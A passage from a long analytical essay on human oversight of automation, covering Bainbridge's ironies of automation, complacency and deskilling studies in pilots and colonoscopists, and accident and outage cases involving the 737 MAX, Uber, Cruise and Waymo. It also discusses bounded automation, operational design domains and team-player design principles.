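She began with designers who regard operators as unreliable and so follow the left-over principle, automating all they can and leaving the rest to the operator. In a chemical plant, the operator might be left to clear a blocked filter, fill in a log and diagnose a runaway reaction. Nobody chose these tasks because people do them well or because they belong together, and the designers may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

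The operator also has to watch for rare faults. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person can't watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms therefore have to detect the faults, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Some plants make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the controller's decisions is no easier. If the controller weighs more variables than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

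An operator who only monitors an automated plant gradually loses the skills she would need to take over. She may once have adjusted the steam valve smoothly, but after years of watching, she may make the temperature swing and be unable to tell whether the fault or her own corrections are causing it. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retain such knowledge by using it. She also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing when she has to take over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

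These claims need separate tests because one can be false while another is true. A perfect alarm, for example, would solve the problem of watching but leave the operator just as unready to act.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people monitored automation in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, while for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching missed faults.

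*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be one of these experiments, with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, of which the routine caught 14 at high reliability and 9 at low reliability. People whose routine alternated between the two were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, but those whose routine had constant reliability never got near that while it was running. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether that constant reliability was high or low, even though the low-reliability routine missed seven faults every ten minutes, which should have been ample warning. The researchers suspected that when a machine always behaves the same way, people settle on an opinion of it early and stop checking.

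When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This qualifies Bainbridge's claim, because it suggests that people missed failures when other work competed for their attention, not because they were incapable of watching. It doesn't refute her claim, because the sessions lasted 30 minutes, about as long as she thought anyone could watch. Failures in the 24-person experiment also came several times an hour even at high reliability, while a plant operator may wait a year for one.

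Professionals seem to be no safer as a fallback than novices. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports complacency in both groups and concludes that simple practice can't overcome it.

### What airline pilots forget

The best evidence on pilots' skill comes from a study in a NASA Boeing 747 simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, fly with and without the automation. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying by hand. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) switched off, and none practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer.

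The pilots still flew well, and most of their errors in handling the aircraft were minor. The exception was the busiest phase, when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In that phase, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it.

Navigation went much worse. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

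The researchers also secretly disabled the alerts and then falsified some instruments. When the altimeter was wrong, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Five of them had never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

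So Bainbridge was mostly wrong about manual skills, at least those that had once been well trained, and apparently right about diagnosis. An experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971 had found the same division in pilots who stopped flying for four months. But nobody had tested the 16 pilots in the later study before they moved to automated aircraft, so the results can't separate skills they had lost from skills they had never fully mastered. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon every week. A real copilot would point out mistakes, but the one in the simulator had instructions not to.

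Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits the idea that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, although weaker navigators may find it harder to follow along.

### Colonoscopists after three months with AI

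A more recent test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors who did these examinations had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4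 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but other changes could. Random assignment decided only whether the AI was on or off after its introduction, so it doesn't rule out other causes for the difference from the months before. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each search took. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which would also be expected if those starting rates had been high partly by luck.

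One of the study's secondary results makes me doubt that lost skill fully explains the decline. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the old rate of 28.4 percent. A tool that normally improves detection should have more than made up for a loss of unaided skill. Perhaps the new patients or the extra work lowered both rates. Or the doctors may have been exposing less of the bowel to the camera, which would have left the AI less to mark.

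The decline was also oddly fast. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such people would hardly change in a few months, so the passage of time alone can't explain the fall. But that argument makes it less likely that the doctors lost skill in three months, and more likely that they were less attentive on days without the AI. The remedies would differ, since a doctor can be attentive again at once but may need months to relearn a skill.

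In a letter to the journal about *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation", in which doctors leave part of the searching to the AI and attend more to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. That would be less alarming, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

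A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, was designed to measure the effect prospectively and still describes the evidence as scarce. Hospitals have good reason to measure how their doctors perform without AI, but not to assume a six-point loss.

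### Handing back a moving car

In a partly automated car, the person may have only seconds to take over. In an invented example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) asks the driver to take over 240 metres before a closed lane. She puts down her phone and has her hands on the wheel after 2 seconds. She then needs 4 more to see that the lane is closed, check her mirror and find a lorry beside her. To stop in the remaining 60 metres, she has to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, close to the limit of an ordinary car on a dry road. If she had braked as soon as she touched the wheel, a third of that deceleration would have been enough.

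If an experimenter timed only the driver's hands, the takeover would seem quick. How hard she brakes, how close she comes to other vehicles and whether she looks before changing lanes are better evidence of whether she was ready. People can also notice a problem and still have trouble responding to it. In the 747 scenario, all the pilots announced that the airspeed was wrong, but half then struggled to keep the aircraft from stalling.

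Alerting the driver to take over earlier would help, but a car can do this only for trouble it has detected. The driver has to be watching already to catch anything else. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian even though a person was employed to watch it.

### Practice, rotation and better displays

More than half of Bainbridge's paper is about remedies, which later accounts often leave out. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, giving them a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to focus on general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought operators of the most successful automated systems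 might need the most training, because they would rarely have to step in.

The evidence for practice is mixed. It probably works for routine skills, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that simulators on ordinary computers can maintain some mental skills. But in a small comparison within their study, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better with the false instruments than the nine who didn't. One explanation they offer is that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which is the weakness Bainbridge had warned about. For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Their letter reports no trial of this, but the records would at least show whether doctors needed the practice.

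Rotation gives people practice during normal work by moving a task back and forth between them and the machine. In a test described in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten minutes, and then took it back. They generally did better at the other tasks while one was automated, and they showed no lasting loss when they took it back. This is encouraging about the handover itself, but ten minutes is too short to lose a skill, and the researchers left open what would happen over longer periods. When asked afterwards about small deviations in the automated task, participants reported only between a quarter and a half of them.

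Deliberately making a machine fail now and then might keep its operator alert, since people performed better with an alternating routine. But Bainbridge had already considered this and thought it a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Scheduled periods of manual control might also keep operators alert, without deceiving them.

She recommended displaying the target next to each reading and wiring the most important instruments directly, so that they would survive a computer failure. She also saw that an automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for it, as the autopilot did on the airliner with the failing engine. She therefore wanted controllers to report unusual changes in the variables they were correcting, and thought that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The ecological displays that Lau and colleagues tested helped nuclear operators only before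 the first alarm, which suggests that good displays help people more with monitoring automation than with taking over from it.

### Stopping without help

Bainbridge's most drastic remedy was not to have a person take over at all. She thought the choice depended mainly on how fast the process moves and how much it costs to stop it.

| Situation | What Bainbridge recommended |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
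| The process can wait several minutes | Let the operator find out what is happening, then shut it down |
| There is less time, but not mere seconds | Have operators rehearse a response until it is automatic, to buy time |
| Harm follows within seconds | Install a reliable automatic response |

She thought engineers should not build the plant if nobody could make the automatic response in the last row reliable enough and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She offered these rules as engineering judgement and did not test them. The last one is hard to dispute, because people cannot diagnose a fault in two seconds, however much they practise.

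When there is time for a person to act, a rough calculation can help. Let *S* be the cost of an automatic stop and *H* the cost of a failure that nobody handles. Let *h* be the share of takeovers that the person gets wrong and *a* the share of automatic stops that don't work. If a successful takeover costs nothing, the automatic stop is cheaper when

*S* < (*h* − *a*)*H*

Suppose an unhandled failure costs a plant £5 million, the operator mishandles 1 takeover in 50, and the stop fails 1 time in 1,000. The right-hand side is then £95,000, so a stop that costs £20,000 in lost production is worth having, but one that costs £200,000 is not. However, *h* is hard to estimate and probably doesn't stay the same. If engineers improve the controller so that the operator takes over once in five years instead of once a month, she gets less practice and *h* is likely to rise. If it rises above 4.1 percent,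 even the £200,000 stop costs less than relying on her.

The formula assumes that stopping makes the process safe. This is usually true of a heated vessel, which cools once the steam valve closes, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. A car can stop by itself, but not safely in the fast lane of a motorway, so its designers have to give it enough sensors and control to reach the hard shoulder after something has failed. On SAE's scale for cars, a person must take over at level 3 when the car signals, while at level 4 the car must reach a safe condition without her. The automatic shutdown at Three Mile Island was not enough to make the reactor safe, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and someone has to keep it covered with water.

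If a process can reach a safe state cheaply and without help, I think it is better to remove the need for a human fallback. There is still a good case for keeping a person where stopping is dangerous or very expensive and she has time to understand the problem, provided that she practises and someone measures how well she does. If harm can occur within seconds and the machine has no safe state, a person in the control room is not much of a safeguard.

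After an automatic stop, someone still has to find the fault and restart the process. This requires the same kind of diagnosis as a takeover, but without the time pressure, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers under those conditions. Once the steam valve is shut and the vessel is cooling, the operator can spend the afternoon finding out why the thermometer read 230.

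## Whether the boundary can be drawn and kept

A safety claim about bounded automation holds only while its assumptions hold, so anyone relying on it needs to know how often cases fall outside the boundary and what happens when they do.

### Where most of the risk can lie

The total risk of failure in a case is

risk = *P*(inside) × *r*(inside) + *P*(outside) × *r*(outside)

where *P* is the probability that the case falls on that side of the boundary and *r* is the chance of failure there. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.1 percent of cases fall outside, and that the machine fails once in a million cases inside and once in ten outside. Out of a million cases, 999,000 are inside and produce about one failure. The other 1,000 produce 100. About 99 percent of the risk therefore comes from cases that the engineer's claim doesn't cover.

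The table compares some ways of improving this invented machine, in failures per million cases.

| Design | Inside | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Never fails inside | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Half as many cases outside | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Recognises nine in ten outside cases and stops; one stop in 1,000 goes wrong | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| The same, but one stop in 20 goes wrong | 1 | 55 | 56 |

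Further proof or testing inside the boundary would barely reduce this machine's failures. Getting it to recognise cases outside the boundary and stop would reduce them far more, provided that stopping is safe. But this depends on how brittle the machine is. If it failed in only one of every 1,000 cases outside the boundary, those cases would contribute as much to its failures as the cases inside.

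The share of cases outside the boundary is also hard to measure. An engineer who reviewed 3,000 representative cases and found none outside could be 95 percent confident only that the true share was below about 0.1 percent, and a share of 0.1 percent is enough to cause the problems described above. The share can also change whenever someone alters the machine's job or its surroundings. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, that nobody can establish an autonomous system's safety once and for all.

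### How Boeing widened a narrow task

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. It moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, became too large. MCAS had few inputs and one permitted action, so it looked like a good candidate for bounded automation.

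Boeing first designed MCAS for fast, tight turns that airline pilots hardly ever fly. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation, about four times the original, and removed the g-force condition. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

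Two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air's in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a sensor reported a dangerously high angle of attack during normal flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. It could push for 10 seconds, stop, and start again 5 seconds later, for as long as the false reading lasted. Lion Air's pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left its name out of their manuals and training.

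Dekker and Woods's *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) treats the accidents as examples of Norbert Wiener's literal-minded machine, which cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in and so takes an action that would be right in a different situation. The Lion Air aircraft's sensor indicated the conditions for which Boeing had built MCAS, although the aircraft's actual attitude was well outside them. If a machine uses a single sensor to check that it is within its boundary, the boundary no longer limits it once that sensor fails.

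The official investigations found a second weak assumption, about the pilots. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that reliance on one sensor had met all the certification requirements because Boeing's assessment had assumed that crews would recognise and correct a malfunction. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the same year that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted stabilizer movement, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. When the sensor actually failed, pilots also had to deal with a stall warning that shook the controls and alerts about speed and altitude. The safety case therefore relied on pilots to handle a harder situation than the one Boeing had tested.

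On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit. They switched off the electric control of the stabilizer and landed safely, but they took minutes to switch it off, and Boeing had assumed in its assessment that pilots would respond within seconds. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and also switched off the electric control, but by then the aircraft was too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the air pressure on the tail. When they switched the electric control back on, MCAS started again.

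An advocate of bounded automation could say that Boeing applied the idea badly. A proper specification would have covered a failed sensor, and someone should have repeated the whole analysis when the task grew. Boeing's repair supports this view, since the revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Dekker and Woods reply that such accidents are instances of one general, inescapable risk, though engineers keep treating them as separate design faults. Two crashes with one design flaw can't establish that the risk is general or inescapable, but they do show that a boundary can move during development without anyone reassessing the whole system, as an international panel of aviation authorities also found. Information about MCAS had reached separate groups of certification staff in fragments, which made its implications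 hard to see.

### What an operational design domain covers

The question is more explicit for driverless cars, because their developers have to state a boundary. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the six levels of driving automation, defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on place, weather and time of day, or features that the traffic or road must have. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only within a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

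When a level 4 car leaves its domain, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which the standard defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane or leave traffic first. The software also determines when a change in conditions requires this response. For example, a car that needs visible lane lines uses its map and the vehicle ahead to cross a short stretch where the lines have faded, and signals for help only if a longer stretch follows.

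The stated domain and the software's competence therefore have different boundaries. The domain is a list of conditions, whereas competence depends on how the software handles whatever happens under those conditions. If the domain includes city streets at night, the software has to handle everything people do there.

### Two collisions inside the boundary

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was driving on a dry road with street lighting, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It was repeating a test route that Uber had chosen. Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Crossing this way is ordinary on a city street, so it makes little sense to say the crash happened outside the conditions Uber meant the car to drive in.

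The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, but the software did not allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", and could not predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The public broadcaster KPBS (2019) also reported that Uber's braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

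The car had enough time to stop. It was travelling at about 19 metres a second and was more than 100 metres away at first detection, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 26 metres. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, immediate hard braking would have cut the impact speed to roughly 6 or 7 metres a second. The Volvo came with an automatic emergency brake, a narrow and well-understood function, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving.

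Uber's remaining safeguard was the operator, who was watching a video on a mobile device. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had reduced the crew from two to one less than five months earlier. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If Uber's claim is right, her crossing was well within what engineers could have specified.

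In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then pulled forward to get out of the traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had permission to run driverless cars in that part of the city at that hour, so this crash too happened inside the stated domain, though the sequence of events was much rarer than someone crossing a road.

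Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the data for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, but it was very dangerous with a person under the car. The attempt to reach a minimal risk condition caused part of the harm, as in the last row of the table, where the machine stops but the stop itself goes wrong too often. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this response. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it thought the company had misrepresented what happened.

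### When hundreds of cars needed help at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes the operating domain that California had approved a month before the fire. Within the permitted area, it covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road, but does not exclude it during power cuts or when traffic lights are dead. Waymo had also designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The outage was therefore within the stated domain, and the software could handle it, at least for one car at one junction.

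Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but at some junctions a car waited for a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed. SAE calls this remote assistance, meaning that the worker gives information or advice while the software keeps driving. For the first few hours there were no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual number, replies slowed, and cars stood waiting at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

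In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or others retrieved the car. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion.

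*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the stranded cars were still on the streets. One of the cars blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, apparently mostly on hold. The agency admitted that its records were not designed to measure the cars' effects and that it could not fully separate those effects from the outage's.

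Such a system can fail abruptly even if no car's software malfunctions and the workers don't slow down. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 cars share 10 remote workers and each request takes 30 seconds. The workers can then answer 1,200 requests an hour. If each car needs help once an hour, there are 800 requests an hour and little waiting. If each car instead needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the workers can still answer only 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 30.

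An engineer who applies the inside-outside formula to one car at a time will miss this, because the risk of stopping depends on how many other cars have stopped. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure", which is fair if the operation counts as part of the system. Cummings drew a similar lesson in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) and called for regulation of how robotaxi companies use remote help.

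Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but the company did not change them as its fleet grew. It had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers had to call its hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, but many of Waymo's needed to move out of the way. SAE's standard permits a car either to stop in place or to move aside first, and neither company could have made its cars safe by always choosing the same one.

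### Whether the cars are safer anyway

The best evidence on Waymo strongly suggests that its driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and none of these cases shows that driverless cars are more dangerous. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analyzed 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025. Compared with human benchmarks for the same cities, the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, but there were so few of these crashes that the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction ran from 39 to 99 percent.

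Unlike a proof, this evidence covers whatever the cars met on those miles, foreseen or not, so it measures the total risk on the left of the formula and not just the part inside the boundary. If Waymo's cars had been very likely to fail whenever something unusual happened, like the invented machine, their crash figures would probably have been worse. An advocate of bounded automation can reasonably count this as a success for gradual expansion within stated limits.

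The comparison was made by researchers Waymo employs, using mileage Waymo supplied, though outsiders can check part of the data because companies must report crashes to the federal regulator. The human benchmarks rely on police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many. The results cover surface streets, while the domain California has since approved also includes freeways. The fleet has also driven too few miles to learn much about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have less than one in 56.7 million. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below that average.

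The crash figures also leave out most of what went wrong in December 2025, because a car that stands at a junction and delays an ambulance by 40 minutes doesn't count as a crash. Citywide emergencies make up very few of a fleet's miles, and the harm in them comes from many cars failing at once, so a good average over ordinary days is weak evidence of how the fleet would behave after an earthquake. Waymo's cars may well prevent many injuries each year and still make a disaster harder to manage.

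California's regulators have not resolved the question either. In August 2026, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan and a paid driverless service in more parts of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the outage and the risk that stalled cars would block its trolleys. CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for deciding whether the cars could operate safely on public roads. They had asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, but their decision concerned passengers and was not a finding about crashes. The DMV had approved the larger area on 21 November 2025, a month before the outage. The CPUC's approval therefore does not show that any regulator had judged the fleet ready for another outage.

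### What happens past the limit

Woods had offered a general account of such events in *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018). Graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, is a system's ability to stretch when surprises push it past the limits it was built for. Woods starts from the claim that every unit in a system, whether a person, a team or a machine, can handle only a finite range of situations, and that events will keep occurring near or beyond the edge of that range, even after the range is enlarged.

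He uses "capacity for manoeuvre" for the room a unit has left to respond to further demands, and calls the unit saturated when that room runs out. A unit behaves very differently near saturation than it does in normal operation, so a good everyday record is weak evidence of how it will perform there. No unit can always avoid saturation by itself, so its neighbours have to notice the danger and lend it some of their own capacity. The theory also predicts that people will often misjudge how close they are to saturation, because conditions change and each unit sees only part of the situation.

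Waymo's outage fits this account well. Its remote workers became saturated, waiting times grew quickly, and its neighbours made up the shortfall, with dispatchers staying on the telephone and firefighters moving the cars. They had little choice, and this took time they needed for the emergency. Waymo's later changes also follow the theory's advice. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act before the queue builds up, and the company can mark a whole district as blacked out so its cars ask for less help.

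But basic queueing theory explains the same delays without a theory of adaptive systems. Woods's claim that every system has limits is also almost impossible to refute, since any failure confirms it and any success can mean that the limit lies further out. The other cases add less evidence. The crew who landed the faulty Lion Air aircraft show that people can sometimes stretch beyond what their training prepared them for. Uber's operator was not watching the road, and Cruise's car carried out a fixed response meant for a different kind of collision. Both are good examples of brittleness, but they give little evidence of what would have made either system stretch.

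The theory would be more useful if it predicted which of two systems would cope better. To test such predictions, researchers could choose several robotaxi fleets with similar domains and crash rates, and record how many remote workers each has per hundred cars, how quickly it can call in more, and what rise in requests would make it withdraw cars. After the next large outage, they could compare how long each fleet's cars blocked streets. If the fleets with more reserve capacity did no better, that would count against the theory. Outsiders currently can't get the necessary figures even for Waymo. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had relative to the size of its fleet.

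## Whether the discipline gives engineers something they can build

Woods's theory can explain why Waymo's remote workers fell behind, but the company could not have used it to work out how many to hire. Critics make the same complaint about cognitive systems engineering in general, that it is good for explaining problems but offers little guidance on how to solve them. Researchers in the field partly agree. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) acknowledge a "lack of large-scale impact" after forty years of design guidance. Since the early 2000s, several groups have tried to turn the theory into requirements, design methods and tests.

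### What makes a machine a team player

The best-known list of requirements is in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004). It starts from what people need to work together: an agreement to cooperate, the ability to predict and direct one another, and shared knowledge that they keep up to date. The agreement, called the Basic Compact, includes a duty to warn the others before dropping out. For instance, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on her emergency blinkers to show that she is no longer driving predictably.

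In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues later grouped most of the ten challenges under three goals: making a machine observable, predictable and directable. The table applies these goals to the hypothetical airliner whose autopilot hid a failing engine.

| Group | Challenge | What the autopilot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | 5. Reveal status and intentions | Show how much correction it is applying |
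| Observable | 6. Interpret signals | Treat the pilot's push on the controls as a sign that she disagrees |
| Observable | 9. Help manage attention | Point out a growing correction, but not every gust |
| Predictable | 1. Keep to a Basic Compact | Give notice before it disconnects |
| Predictable | 2. Model the others' intentions | Recognise that the pilot is diverting to another airport |
| Predictable | 3. Be mutually predictable | Respond to the same drift in the same way each time |
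| Directable | 4. Accept direction | Let the pilot limit how far it may correct without asking |
| Directable | 7. Negotiate goals | Ask whether height or speed matters more when it can't hold both |
| Ungrouped | 8. Plan collaboratively | Treat the route as a draft that either can revise |
| Ungrouped | 10. Control the cost of coordinating | Do all this without a stream of messages |

Some of these are much easier to build than others. Showing the size of the correction requires one more gauge, but recognising what a pilot intends is still a research problem. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation that existed at the time or was expected soon could fully enter into the kind of compact people make with each other.

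Even the easier items leave the engineer with hard decisions. An alert that sounds when the autopilot has used 30 percent of its available correction may go off in ordinary turbulence, while one set at 90 percent may leave the pilot only seconds to react. Klein and colleagues warned that fixed thresholds usually come too early or too late. They asked how a machine should decide when to report that it is nearing its limit, but did not answer.

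The requirements can also conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's way of working becomes harder to predict, so the operator may be reluctant to adapt in return.

For the fourth challenge, they recommended policies, which are rules that limit what a machine may do in a given context. People can tighten or loosen a policy while the machine is running, depending on how competent they judge it to be.

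### One row of an interdependence table

Johnson and colleagues complained that lists of good team behaviour give engineers little practical guidance. In their alternative, coactive design, the designer works out where people and machines depend on one another. A dependency is hard if one party can't do the work without the other, and soft if help would only make the work faster or more reliable.

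Meeting one need can create another. A guide dog, for example, helps a blind person get around, but the person now has to tell the dog where to go. Johnson and colleagues therefore want designers to revisit the analysis after every change.

The designer breaks the job into steps, lists what each step requires, and names who could perform it and who could assist. A colour code shows how able each of them is. One worked example uses a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis that had to find its way past obstacles with remote help from a person. The step in this example is deciding whether the robot can get past an obstacle.

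| Question | Answer for this step |
|---|---|
| Who can do it? | The robot, but not reliably |
| Who can assist? | The person, who can make the judgement more reliable |
| What must the person see? | The obstacle |
| What must the robot receive? | The person's judgement, in a form that changes what it does next |
| What must the person be able to count on? | That the robot will ask before it moves on |

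Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the user did not answer in time, the robot decided for itself. This is roughly level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but an engineer could not have worked out from the level alone that the robot should send a picture.

The row is specific enough to build from, but its weakness is that the robot asks only when it is unsure. If the robot meets 200 obstacles, it might misjudge 20 of them and ask a person, who is always right, about 40. Five mistakes remain if those 40 include 15 of the 20 it would misjudge, but 15 remain if they include only 5. An engineer could add a row for recognising doubtful cases, but she would have to realise that this is a separate step.

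### A winning robot

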